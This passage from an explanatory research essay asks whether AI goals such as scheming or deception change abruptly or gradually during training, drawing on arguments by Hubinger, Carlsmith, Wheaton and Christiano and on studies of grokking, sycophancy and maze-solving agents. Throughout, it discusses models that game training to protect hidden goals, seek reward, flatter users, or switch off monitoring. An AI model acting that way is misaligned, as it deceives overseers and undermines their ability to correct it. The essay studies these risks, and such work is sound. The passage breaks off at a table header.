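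Hubinger calls removing the time limit a "really short and simple modification", because the model already has the planning ability it needs. He expects a pointer to be harder to get right. A duckling can find its mother with the simple rule of following the first thing it sees, but the rule fails if a human raised the duckling. SGD would have to correct every such mistake in a pointer, whereas a schemer would correct its own behaviour as soon as it learned what training rewarded.

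He also expects the goal to stop changing, or "crystallize", afterwards, apart from the effects of regularisation such as weight decay. A schemer whose goal is to get coins behaves the same way in training as one whose goal is to get stamps or paperclips, so reward no longer favours one goal over another. Because the initial change raises reward, it might be visible in the training curve, unlike a mouse's switch from cheese to corner when the cheese never moves.

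A simple calculation shows how a small edit could have such a large effect. Suppose a model's concern for the future depends only on an hourly discount factor, and the model expects to be free of training in 1,000 hours. With a factor of 0.99, a coin at that time is worth about 0.00004 of a coin now. With a factor of 0.999, it is worth about 0.37. Raising the factor by less than 1% makes a coin 1,000 hours away about 8,500 times as valuable to the model.

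Carlsmith replies that SGD cannot simply "hop" to a nearby goal that would score better, because each small change along the way has to raise reward. In the example above, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.991 would make a distant coin worth about 0.00012 of a coin now, which is still too little to affect the model's choices. Reward would stay the same, so SGD would not push the discount factor any higher.

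A slightly longer time horizon could lower reward. The model might give up coins in this episode to get more in the next one. It would still have no prospect of escaping training, and so no reason to scheme. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. A tiny adjustment to the connections in his brain seems unlikely to turn him into someone devoted to the distant future.

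Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's talk, questioned whether removing the time limit is simple, since the model would also need to be able to plan over long periods, and some proxies make sense only at a particular time, such as starting to wrap up a task near the end of an episode. He also doubted that a large gap would form between a model's knowledge and its goals. If the model represents its goals with the same concepts it uses to understand the world, the goals should improve smoothly as its understanding does.

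Carlsmith considers the need for small rewarded steps a relatively strong objection, but not a decisive one. People have wrongly argued that eyes could not evolve through small improvements, and a network's weights can change in a vast number of directions. He suggests that SGD may work as well as it does because spaces with so many dimensions often contain unexpected paths.

If SGD can follow such a path, a schemer may be close by, because almost any goal might motivate scheming if it becomes sufficiently long-term and ambitious. But Carlsmith points out that good goals may be close by too, because training has been pushing the model towards them from the start. For example, a model that has learned to collect round gold objects in each episode may need only a small correction to collect gold coins instead. That change could be at least as easy as making it pursue round gold objects for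 all time.

He also describes two routes to scheming that largely avoid the problem. In one, a long-term drive appears among many others and produces a little scheming. SGD then strengthens that part of the model because each small increase raises reward. The takeover would be gradual, although it could follow an S-shaped curve if the scheming part grew faster as it gained influence.

In the other, the model already has a long-term goal before it knows that it is in training. Once it understands its situation, it starts gaming the training to protect that goal, so its strategy changes without SGD having to change the goal. This is probably the strongest argument for an abrupt change, since a single realisation could affect the model's behaviour across many tasks. But Carlsmith notes that it does not explain why the model would have acquired a long-term goal. Until the model understands that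 it is in training, developers can offer it chances to give up reward now for coins later, and train it not to take them.

Hubinger himself described one such change of goal as gradual. Asked how SGD would replace proxies with a pointer, he answered that the change would be "incremental and continuous", with a new circuit slowly taking over from the old proxies. In a later post, *Sticky goals*, he called it "quite unclear" whether SGD would be more likely to install a pointer or to make the proxies long-term.

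### How goals would have to be stored

Steinhardt defines deception by behaviour and reward, so his threshold does not require a model to store a goal. But deception can appear suddenly across many tasks only if the model's behaviour on those tasks depends on something shared, such as a general estimate of the chance of detection. If the model has a separate habit for each kind of task, the habits will pass their thresholds at different times and deception will spread gradually.

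In the developmental argument, a goal is a structure in the weights, much like a circuit. It can have its own transition only if it is distinct enough for training to move from a solution without it to one with it. A goal made up of many small tendencies, each developing at its own pace, might never have such a transition.

Hubinger's gold-coin example requires the most specific arrangement, in which the model stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it, so that the same planning ability immediately serves the new goal. Carlsmith describes this as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-achieving engine", and doubts that human minds work this way. In a related argument about simplicity, Hubinger divides a model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and an objective, but he doubts that real models will look exactly like that. If a model's goals are instead a tangle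 of habits and impulses, SGD would have to change much more than one goal to make it a schemer.

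## The case that goals change gradually or on their own schedule

Some researchers accept the findings on capabilities but do not expect goals to change in the same way. One reason is that a model's goals may be a collection of habits. If those habits change at different times, the overall tendency shifts gradually, even if each habit changes quickly. Another reason is that a language model may already have concepts of many aims and characters when pre-training ends, so post-training only has to select among them. A goal could then change without a new circuit forming. Both reasons cast doubt on the analogy with grokking, but only the first suggests that goals change gradually, because selection can be quick.

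### Why deception might grow smoothly

The smoothing argument comes from a 2022 discussion about differences between model sizes. Nanda had co-written a post about seven benchmark tasks on which accuracy rose steeply at a certain size, while the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it) rose smoothly. The post proposed tracking the log-likelihood of deceptive or power-seeking behaviour to learn whether the behaviour would eventually appear, though not when.

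Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explained in the comments how smooth progress can produce a jump. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the whole task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time.

Christiano guessed that deception would emerge considerably more smoothly than the benchmark trends, which he already considered much smoother than true phase changes. He reasoned that a quantity tends to change more smoothly the more things it combines. This is why a language model's overall loss changes smoothly even when individual circuits form quickly. Similarly, a general tendency to deceive might draw on many skills and habits, none of which would change it much alone.

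A later commenter made a similar point when writing about singular learning theory. The commenter expected the behaviours that matter most for safety to involve a large share of the network's weights, and expected training to produce them either without anything like a phase transition or through a huge number of tiny ones that average out. Something like this may already happen in grokking. When a reader asked about runs in which generalisation takes up most of the training, a researcher in the field guessed that the network goes through many phase transitions as it slowly generalises.

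But Christiano's argument that combining many things makes a curve smoother applies to sums and averages, such as the share of all situations in which a model deceives people. A single elaborate deception is more like the 20-step task, because the model has to notice the opportunity, invent a story and keep to it, and one slip can ruin the attempt. The model's success rate could therefore rise steeply even if each skill improves slowly. If it deceives only when it expects to succeed, as in Steinhardt's example, the shift to deceiving people might also happen over a short period.

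Christiano thought abrupt changes could still come from phase changes inside a model, from measurements that hide progress, or from reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn from a good strategy only once it has tried it. He expected that after most surprises, people would conclude that they had not known what to measure.

Others in the discussion doubted that smooth curves would help much to predict new abilities. One objected that the log-likelihood might rise smoothly on every task, including those where accuracy never jumps, so it would not show which abilities were about to appear. Another pointed out that larger models become more coherent in general, which makes coherent deception more likely along with every other coherent behaviour. In results that Wei and colleagues published in 2022, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers both rose with model size, and separated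 only in models trained with more than about 10²² calculations. A researcher would therefore need to compare the probability of deceptive answers with that of honest ones.

Nanda expected phase changes to be a big deal, and took his grokking work as evidence that they are tied to the formation of circuits. But he did not find it obvious that a sophisticated behaviour such as deception would be a single circuit. Whether it is one circuit or many affects how fast the change would be and how well researchers could follow it. Nanda told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, that he had tried hard to understand the grokking network at the end of training, and that what happened during training then "just fell out". To follow the development of deception in this way, researchers would first need to understand the finished behaviour as well as he understood that network, which would be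 much harder if it involved many circuits.

### How long a "sudden" change lasts

Even when training produces an S-shaped curve, the change may take longer than the word "sudden" suggests. The commenter on singular learning theory responded to a claim that most phase transitions take relatively few training steps by saying that all known examples seem to cover a fairly large share of the run, perhaps more than 5%, measured on a logarithmic scale of training steps.

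On such a scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. If a run lasts N steps, a change that covers a fraction f of the scale multiplies the step count by

N^f

between its start and its end. With a million steps and f = 0.05, this is about 2. A change that only just meets the commenter's figure therefore takes as long as all the training before it. If it starts at step 1,000 it ends at step 2,000, and if it starts at step 400,000 it ends at step 800,000.

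Induction heads roughly fit this pattern. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the amount of training also doubled during the change. If each step used about a million tokens, as in their small models, the change covered between 5% and 6% of the logarithmic scale.

Two of the other changes, BERT's jump in grammar and the final drop in test loss on modular addition, were narrower. Each ended at about 1.5 times the step at which it began, so it covers only about 4% of the logarithmic scale, even if the scale stops at the end of the change. A longer run would make that share smaller. The commenter's 5%, which had a question mark after it, holds only as a rough figure.

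The figure also depends on the unit. For a run of a million steps, 5% of the logarithmic scale is a factor of about 2. If each step uses a million tokens, the same run covers 10¹² tokens, and 5% is a factor of about 4. Training a small model for far longer than it needs would also distort the comparison, because any change would then look narrow. The commenter excluded such cases, such as a model with 3 million weights trained on 10²⁰ tokens.

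In pre-training, a doubling usually leaves plenty of time for tests. A developer who tested every 1,000 steps would have about 100 checkpoints from a change that ran from step 100,000 to step 200,000. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can be much shorter. In a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps, 5% of the logarithmic scale is a factor of about 1.4, so a change of that length that began at step 110 would end by about step 155. A doubling that began at step 40 would take only 40 steps. A developer who tested every 100 steps would have no checkpoints from during either change.

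It is also unclear whether to count steps from the start of pre-training or from the start of fine-tuning. Most of the known examples come from networks that began with random weights, whereas fine-tuning may begin after a million steps of pre-training. If the count includes those steps, a change that takes 45 steps of fine-tuning covers almost none of the scale, and we would not expect it under the 5% rule, but if the count starts with fine-tuning, the rule allows it. The rule therefore gives some reassurance about changes during pre-training but very little about post-training, when developers try to shape a model's goals.

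### Characters that are already there

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that a pre-trained model does not really have goals and is not good at controlling events over a long period. In his account, fine-tuning makes the model better at goal-directed behaviour, but by then it has already learned most of its concepts.

To predict text well, a model has to imitate many kinds of people. By 2022, users could already get a language model to play a con artist talking to another character. Such a model can write deceptive text without having a deceptive aim of its own. It has this skill before post-training, which affects whether the model answers a user's request for advice as a helpful assistant or as something closer to the con artist. In grokking, by contrast, the network has to build the rotation circuit before it can generalise.

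Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how fast training could select one character over another. Suppose a model's behaviour is a mixture of two characters, and the second has a 10% share. A training example that is r times as likely to come from the second character multiplies that character's odds by r. To reach a 90% share, its odds must rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. If r is 2, this takes seven examples. If r is 1.01, it takes about 440. If r is 1, the examples fit both characters equally well and the mixture never changes.

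SGD does not apply Bayes' rule directly, and the number of steps it needs also depends on the size of its updates. Still, unlike the gradual view, this one allows for abrupt change. If something shared across tasks determines which character a model plays, its behaviour on many tasks could change within a few steps, without any new ability. The timing would depend mainly on the post-training data rather than on the model's capability. If each habit has its own mixture, selection would be gradual too. Measuring how models' values change during post-training can help distinguish these cases.

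Pre-training might also limit what post-training can select. Murfet has suggested that a network's representations "mature" during training and become rather rigid, and that the usual kinds of post-training seem to make only shallow changes. He was not sure that this limit is fundamental. If it is, pre-training would settle much of what a model could come to value before developers started training it as an assistant.

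### The order in which a schemer would have to develop

Because pre-training comes first, a model may understand what its developers want before it has any goals of its own. In 2023 David Wheaton used this order to argue that scheming is less than 1% likely to arise by default in transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) if developers build it with methods like those in use at the time.

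In his analysis, a schemer needs goal-directed behaviour, goals that extend beyond the current training episode, an understanding of the intended goal, and situational awareness. By situational awareness he means that the model knows it is in training and understands how its actions affect the way training changes it. The outcome depends on the order in which these develop:

- If the model understands the intended goal before it becomes goal-directed, or at about the same time, training can point it at the goal it already understands. There is no reason to build a separate proxy.
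- If it becomes goal-directed first, then understands the intended goal, and only later acquires long-term goals, it will spend some time openly pursuing a flawed proxy. This will cost it reward, and training can correct the proxy.
- If it acquires a long-term proxy goal before it understands the intended goal, or at about the same time, it can start scheming once it is aware of its situation. Training then no longer corrects the proxy.

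The first two cases depend on training examples in which a model with a proxy goal would behave differently from an aligned one, unless it were deceptive. Moving the cheese in the maze creates such examples. Wheaton argues that anyone who predicts scheming already assumes they exist, since a model whose proxy always earned full reward would have no reason to pretend.

The model's understanding does not have to be perfect. Suppose developers want it to follow instructions within ethical limits, and it misunderstands some of the limits. If its goal is to respect the limits as it understands them, it cannot scheme, because it believes it is already doing what the developers want. When its mistakes lower its reward, training improves its understanding and its goal together. But a model whose goal is to make paperclips can use the same flawed understanding to score well, then keep learning what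 the developers want without changing its goal.

Wheaton also argues that long-term goals will come late. In pre-training, the loss scores each prediction separately, so a model gains nothing by sacrificing one prediction to improve a later one. In fine-tuning, SGD improves performance on the current batch of examples and does not reward a model for sacrificing that performance to do better in episodes outside the batch. If developers reward something that happens later, they only make the episode longer. He expects them to train for long-term goals eventually, but to start with shorter tasks, which would give a model time to learn the intended goal first.

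A schemer needs both situational awareness and long-term goals, but Wheaton argues that training would not push a model towards either if it starts with neither. His reason is that the gradient measures the effect of changing each weight alone, and neither property helps with scheming if the other is completely absent. The circuit with output ab also had a zero gradient at a = b = 0, however, and training still worked because both parts started slightly above zero. A model might likewise acquire some awareness for another reason, such as answering questions about itself, and a longer-term goal could then begin to increase its reward. Wheaton's stronger argument is that a slightly longer time horizon would reduce the model's reward, as in the gold-coin example.

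Wheaton's estimate leaves out one kind of training gaming, in which a model values reward for its own sake and can exploit flaws in its grading without any long-term goal. Even if he is right about schemers, a model could still change quickly from honest work to seeking reward. He also limits the argument to areas with plenty of pre-training data, which may exclude robotics.

### Objections to the ordering

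Carlsmith agrees that developers have an advantage before a model becomes situationally aware, because they can still train ambitious goals away. But they may not think of every ambitious goal that fits the training data, and they may not be able to detect or control when the model becomes aware.

A pre-trained model may also be close to situational awareness already. Carlsmith points out that it has much of the relevant general knowledge, even if it does not yet know that this knowledge applies to itself. Wheaton had argued that internet text gives a model little reason to learn that it is a model. Even if that is right, the model could learn what it is early in post-training. Carlsmith expects developers to tell a model what they want from the start of fine-tuning, and those instructions could easily reveal that it is an AI.

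Long-term goals could also form after a model has gained awareness. Carlsmith imagines a capable model reflecting on its tendencies and working out what it really wants. If its developers were training it for an ambitious long-term task but specified the aim imprecisely, it might settle on a long-term goal they did not intend. He notes that developers arguably train for long-term outcomes already; for example, they want a model to refuse to help make a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for decades. A change through reflection could be fast, since it would not need a long series of weight updates, but it would last only if training reinforced it or the model kept reaching the same conclusion.

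The order might not matter. If SGD strongly favours one kind of final model, enough training may produce that model whatever came first. Carlsmith gives two examples with opposite results. Training might first produce a power-seeker with long-term goals, then gradually turn it into a model that seeks reward within the episode, because that model needs less reasoning. Or training might first produce the reward-seeker, then gradually turn it into a schemer, because a schemer can have a simpler goal.

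He sets this possibility aside for much of his analysis and assumes that the order has a lasting effect. The BERT experiments somewhat support that assumption for capabilities, since a temporary penalty could prevent the jump in grammar even after the researchers lifted it. The same may not be true of goals.

### If models have no clean goals

Wheaton treats a goal as something that training can point at one concept or another. Carlsmith often reasons similarly, but he calls this the "clean goal-directedness" frame and doubts that real models fit it. If a model's motives are a mixture of habits, rules and partial aims, it may not become goal-directed at any single time. For example, it might understand honesty before it learns to answer factual questions, but pick up a habit of flattering users before it understands why that is a fault.

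Messy motives count against Hubinger's small edit, but they also weaken Wheaton's reassurance, because training would have to correct many tendencies, and the examples that expose one might not expose another. Some researchers have also suggested that a model's beliefs and intentions may belong to the model as a whole. If so, it would be a mistake to look for the circuit that contains an intention, and how fast circuits form might reveal little about how fast intentions change.

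However, selection does not require clean goals. A con artist's habits tend to occur together in the text a model learns from, so the model may learn them as a package, even if no single part of the network stores the con artist's aim. Training that strengthened one habit could then strengthen the others, and a messy set of motives could change quickly. If the model had learned each habit separately, the same training would change one and leave the rest mostly unchanged.

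## Is a goal one mechanism or many separate dispositions?

How fast a model's goal can change depends heavily on whether its dispositions change together or one at a time. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in one kind of situation, such as praising a user's poem. If many dispositions depend on a single mechanism, the goal can change as fast as that mechanism does. If the goal is only a convenient name for a hundred separate dispositions, it changes at their average speed.

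### How long the wait lasts

Suppose first that a task depends on a single part of strength a, with a loss of ½(1 − a)². Training improves the part fastest at the start, when the error is largest, and more slowly as a approaches 1, so the curve has no plateau.

The earlier example of two parts that are useful only together gives an S-shaped curve instead. With a loss of ½(1 − ab)², equal starting values and very small steps, the product s = ab obeys

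ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

While s is tiny, it grows exponentially. In the equation's exact solution, ln(s/(1 − s)) rises by 2 per unit of time.

| Starting value of s | Wait to reach 0.1 | Rise from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.2 |

When the parts start weaker, the plateau lasts longer but the rise takes the same time, so the change looks more sudden. In the first row, the rise ends at about 1.6 times its starting time, close to the ratios of 1.5 to 2 for induction heads and BERT's jump in grammar. In the second row, the ratio is about 1.3.

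Adding a third part has a much larger effect. Two parts that each start at 0.01 give the first row of the table. With three such parts, the wait is about 98 units and the rise is still about 2. The wait is long because each part's push is now proportional to the product of the other two, which is only 0.0001 at the start.

In numerical experiments that replaced a and b with matrices, the plateau was long when the target contained only a few independent patterns. It vanished when the target contained as many patterns as the matrices could hold, because the random starting weights were already close to some of the patterns and the network learned different patterns at different times. The plateau returned when the experiments used Adam, a widely used alternative to plain SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight. So even in this toy model, whether a change looks sudden can depend on the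 training method.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to post-training. If pre-training has already built the parts, the change starts as soon as training rewards it. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) has an arithmetic example. Small networks trained only on addition plateaued, while those also trained on other operations developed an orderly internal representation of numbers before they became accurate at addition. In another run, the representation formed during joint training on addition and multiplication and persisted when training shifted to addition alone. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores a similar dependence on the starting point in reinforcement learning, where a tendency that starts stronger can grow faster.

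All this assumes that training rewards every small increase in s. Carlsmith objected to Hubinger's gold-coin example, arguing that a slightly longer time horizon would not raise reward and might lower it. If so, s would stay the same or shrink.

### What averaging does to a hundred switches

Suppose a model has 100 dispositions, each of which takes 200 training steps to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength. The midpoints of these switches are spaced evenly over 10,000 steps, so one disposition switches every 100 steps and about two are switching at any time. The average strength of all 100 reaches 10% after about 1,000 steps and 90% after about 9,000, so the average takes about 8,000 steps to make a change that each disposition makes in 200.

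Christiano's expectation that deception would emerge smoothly rests on this arithmetic. But any one disposition can still change abruptly. If a developer worries mainly that a model will hide its mistakes, the relevant change takes 200 steps, even if the model's overall character takes 8,000 to change.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out a formal version in which each skill is a product of two parts. With the target set to 1, the strength of skill k after T steps is

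s_k(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/s_k(0) − 1)e^(−2ηp_kT))

Here s_k(0) is the skill's starting strength, η is the learning rate and p_k is the share of training examples that use the skill. A skill that appears half as often takes twice as long to start rising and twice as long to finish.

One test of the formula used a two-layer network that had to learn five tasks. In each task, the network saw 32 binary digits and had to tell whether a particular three of them contained an odd or even number of ones, without being told which three. Some tasks appeared more often than others, and the formula implied that the rarest would take about 13 times as long to learn as the most common. Once calibrated on a single task, the formula predicted roughly when the network would learn each of the five.

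The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill. Several neurons contributed to a skill and followed S-shaped curves at different speeds, so even one skill's learning curve was partly an average. With many skills, the model's total loss falls along a smooth curve known as a power law. For the frequencies in this experiment, each doubling of training time would cut the loss by about 23%.

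The model assumes that skills are completely separate, as the gradual view does, so it shows what follows from that assumption but does not test it. If dispositions are also separate, the ones that matter only in rare situations will change last. For example, a habit that affects one training example in a thousand would change a thousand times more slowly than one that affects every example. Chances to switch off a monitoring system are probably rare in training, so a separate disposition to take them would change slowly. But if that disposition depended on the same mechanism as everyday habits, it could change along with them, even if training never included such a chance.

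*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that averaging hides sudden changes in language models' predictions. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of test passages. The loss on a token typically stayed high, dropped within a limited stretch of training and then levelled off. These drops had similar shapes but came at very different times. Using one typical shape and the distribution of those times, the team could reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. They found the same pattern in more than 110 runs that varied the amount of data and the size of the model, up to about 6 billion weights.

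Some tokens followed nearly the same curve in runs with different random seeds, which suggests that the timing of learning depends mainly on the text. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to passages with many tokens that a model was about to learn, its loss on the test passages fell 11% faster.

Even the loss on one token can combine several changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped the digits of the answers by the shape of their loss curves. This separated the hundreds from the tens but did not reveal when the network learned to carry a one. In the best group, only 51% of the digits involved carrying. With POLCA, their method for splitting each change in loss among different directions in weight space, they found a group in which 97% did. Both studies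 measured predictions, which have a right answer, rather than dispositions, but a smooth average could hide sudden changes in dispositions too.

Scoring can have the opposite effect and create a jump, as in Christiano's 20-step task. If a deception works only when all ten of its parts succeed, and the reliability of each part rises from 50% to 90%, the chance that the whole deception works rises from 0.1% to 35%. Researchers can anticipate such a jump by measuring the parts separately. But the jump still matters in practice, because the harm comes from deceptions that succeed as a whole.

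### When the switches line up

Averaging smooths the curve only if the dispositions switch at different times. If a shared cause makes all 100 switch together, their average also rises in 200 steps. Suppose instead that only half share a cause and switch together at step 5,000, while the rest switch at even intervals as before. The average then climbs slowly to about 25%, jumps to about 75% within a few hundred steps, and climbs slowly again.

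Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, showed how one shared structure can lead to several abilities. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about meaning, such as that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The network had to write valid sentences, unscramble sentences and build sentences from given words.

The model learned most of the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never choosing a verb that suited its subject and object to almost always doing so. Shortly afterwards, it suddenly got better at unscrambling sentences and building them from given words, which both depend on knowing which words belong together.

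The model took longer to learn the rules for adjectives, and the team proposed an explanation for the timing. They treated each kind of thing, such as humans, as a network of links between nouns and the properties that the training text had paired with them. If the text describes both a man and a lawyer as tall, and also describes the man as stoic, the model can infer from these links that a lawyer can be stoic too. At first the links form many small clusters. Beyond a threshold, most of the clusters suddenly join into one large one, a change called percolation, and the model can then work out many pairs it has never seen.

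For E nouns and K properties, the threshold comes when the text has included about √(EK) different pairs. The experiment had 90 nouns and 1,800 properties of each kind, which gives a threshold of about 400 pairs out of 162,000. The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties makes the transition come twice as late. The network's choice of adjectives followed this rule, but unscrambling sentences with adjectives was delayed about eightfold, which the theory did not explain. Abilities that depend on the same structure may therefore appear at different times if each also needs something the others don't.

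Dispositions can change at the same time even if they don't share a structure. In the formula of Nam and colleagues, two completely separate skills rise together if they start equally strong and are equally common in the data. Developers could also set off many separate changes at once by starting to reward something new. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that tasks with similar internal representations follow similar learning curves. If this also holds for dispositions, researchers might be able to predict which ones will change together.

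Training might also favour a shared cause over separate habits. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which more varied tasks make a general tendency to seek reward more likely to become dominant, even if it starts out rare. This is because the general tendency can be reinforced in every task, while a habit that is useful in only one task is reinforced only there.

### One aim or several inside the mouse

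Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside the maze-running mouse of Langosco and colleagues. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the way to the cheese and the way to the upper right corner. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71% of the time, while a formula based on three distances was right 82% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close by. This suggests that the mouse had at least two aims and that its surroundings affected which one it followed.

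About halfway through the network, the team found 11 channels (grids of internal signals laid out like the maze) that tracked the position of the cheese. By raising a single signal out of 32,768, they could often make the mouse ignore the real cheese and head for the place that signal indicated. Altering all 11 channels worked only slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in other ways.

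This result partly supports both views. The mouse used the same navigation ability to pursue whatever target the signal indicated, roughly as Hubinger's argument requires. But the network stored the cheese's position in several places, and the edit redirected the mouse only part of the time. The researchers also chose the edit themselves, whereas training would make a similar change only if it raised reward, and probably by changing weights that affect many signals at once.

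### Separate habits with shared side effects

For language models, some of the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. It included only questions that the model answered correctly when the user had made no claim.

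For each behaviour, the team found the direction in the model's internal signals that best distinguished it. In the early layers, true and false agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Praise had a separate direction throughout. When the team strengthened or weakened the signals along one direction, the matching behaviour changed a lot and the other two changed little. They found the same pattern in several models.

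Separate mechanisms can still change at the same time. If human raters like both praise and agreement, training will strengthen both. The experiment shows that researchers can change one without the other, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would.

Comparisons between models suggest more unity. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty under pressure and acceptance of correction. Models that did well on one tended to do well on others, and a single general factor accounted for a substantial share of the variation. Self-preservation was an exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on the general factor. These behaviours may share a mechanism, but the pattern could also arise because some developers put more effort into all of them, in which case each might still have its own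 mechanism.

A better test is to change one trait and see which others change with it. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) did this with 24 traits in three models, strengthening one trait at a time through instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning. On average, the other traits shifted about a quarter as much as the target. We would expect a much larger shift if all the traits depended on one mechanism, and almost none if they were fully separate.

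A quarter is probably too high an estimate of how much the traits share, because some of the shift was drift that occurred whichever trait the team targeted. But a smaller set of traits could be more closely linked than that, since the 24 covered a wide range. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half the variation. Some links were unexpected. For example, fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

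The side effects also depended on the training method. Fine-tuning had similar side effects in different models (a correlation of 0.71), but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had less similar side effects when they targeted the same traits (0.42). If each trait belonged to a fixed set that changed together, the method should matter less, so which dispositions change together seems to depend partly on how developers train the model.

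### What would favour each view

Abrupt change would be most plausible if behaviour in many situations depended on one internal signal, and if training could redirect that signal through small steps that each raised reward. Later work has found shared "persona" directions in language models, which may be signals of this kind. The change would probably come after a long delay if it needed several parts that were all weak at the start, but it could begin at once if pre-training had already built those parts.

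The case for gradual change would be strongest if researchers could edit each disposition separately and training one had little effect on the others. It would also help if training used some dispositions more often than others, since they would then switch at different times. Storing a goal in several places would slow a change only if training altered the copies at different times.

Researchers could measure the speed of the overall change directly by testing many dispositions separately at closely spaced checkpoints. They would then compare how far apart in time the midpoints of the switches are spread with how long one disposition takes to switch. In the example of 100 dispositions, the spread is 50 times as long as each switch, so the overall change is gradual. If the spread were shorter than a single switch, the overall change would be almost as abrupt as that switch.

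The midpoints could line up because the dispositions share a mechanism or because a new reward set off many separate changes. To find out which, researchers could train a model on some of the dispositions and leave out every situation that involves the others. If the others still switched at the same time, the dispositions would probably share a mechanism.

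## Do agents trained by reward switch aims in stages?

Testing many dispositions at closely spaced checkpoints is hard with a language model but much easier in a small grid, where researchers can work out what an agent would do in every possible situation. Elliott and colleagues did this with a mouse that learns to find cheese. Their agents kept to one policy for a long time, then changed fairly quickly to another. In many runs, the mouse headed for a corner of the grid before it learned to head for the cheese wherever it was. This looks like a change of goal during training, though the mouse may only have learned new moves.

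### Why a worse policy can win at first

The team started from the idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights. In ordinary statistics, belief in a set of weights depends on how well those weights predict the data. An agent collects reward instead of making predictions, so the team borrowed a rule from control theory under which a policy is less probable the more it costs. After n episodes, the belief in a set of weights w is proportional to

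φ(w) × e^(−nG_n(w))

Here φ(w) is the belief before any data, and G_n(w) is the policy's average regret, estimated from the n episodes. Each extra unit of total regret divides the belief by about 2.7.

The episodes usually come from earlier versions of the agent, and the estimate corrects for this. If a policy is twice as likely to make the moves in an episode as the agent that made them, that episode counts double. The learner can therefore assess policies it has never tried.

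The theory compares two kinds of policy, such as heading for the corner and heading for the cheese, by adding up the belief in each one's region of weight space. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of this total. After a large number n of episodes, F is about nG + λ log n, where G is the regret and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The second term reflects how much room there is around the solution. Belief in nearby weights stays high only if they add less than about 1/n to the regret. The volume of such weights shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), and taking minus the logarithm of this volume gives λ log n.

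For example, suppose a solution depends on one weight, and moving that weight a distance w from its best value adds w² to the regret. Then λ is 1/2, and after 10,000 episodes the weight has to stay within 0.01 of its best value. In a flatter solution, where the same move adds only w⁴, λ is 1/4 and the weight can be up to 0.1 away, ten times as far.

Simple policies tend to have more room of this kind. A mouse that always moves up or left can ignore where the cheese is, so the weights that process the cheese's position hardly matter. This advantage can outweigh a higher regret until the number of episodes reaches the critical value n*.

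### A switch within 200 episodes

Elliott and colleagues estimated an average LLC of 126.17 for corner-seeking policies and 328.69 for cheese-seeking ones, a difference of 202.52. Suppose, for illustration, that seeking the corner adds 0.05 to the regret. Dividing the difference in LLC by the difference in regret gives a value of about 4,050 for n*/log n*, so n* is about 43,000 episodes.

Near that point, each episode shifts the log odds by about 0.045. The odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the corner to 100 to 1 in favour of the cheese within about 200 episodes, so the episode number at the end of the switch is about 1.005 times the number at the start. The capability changes in real networks were much more gradual, with ratios of 1.5 or more.

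This prediction is about the idealised learner, which changes differently from a real agent. Halfway through the switch, the learner assigns equal probability to a complete corner-seeker and a complete cheese-seeker, and it never has to turn one into the other. An agent trained by SGD has only one set of weights, so it has to pass through whatever policies lie in between.

### Three policies in one run

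The mouse can move up, down, left or right in the open 11-by-11 grid, which has a wall around it, and the network that controls the mouse sees the whole grid. Elliott and colleagues trained the network with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes moves more likely when more reward follows them. Each update used 9,600 episodes of up to 64 moves, and a full run had 8,138 updates.

The team varied how often the cheese appeared in a random cell instead of the top left corner (40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of episodes) and the discount factor (0.97, 0.98 or 0.99). They trained 14 or 15 agents with different random seeds for each of the twelve combinations. To measure complexity, they trained 25 agents with 60% random placement and a discount factor of 0.98. They chose these settings because this combination most often produced two clear transitions, so the results from these 25 agents overstate how common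 such transitions are.

The agents began by moving at random, then typically went through three phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
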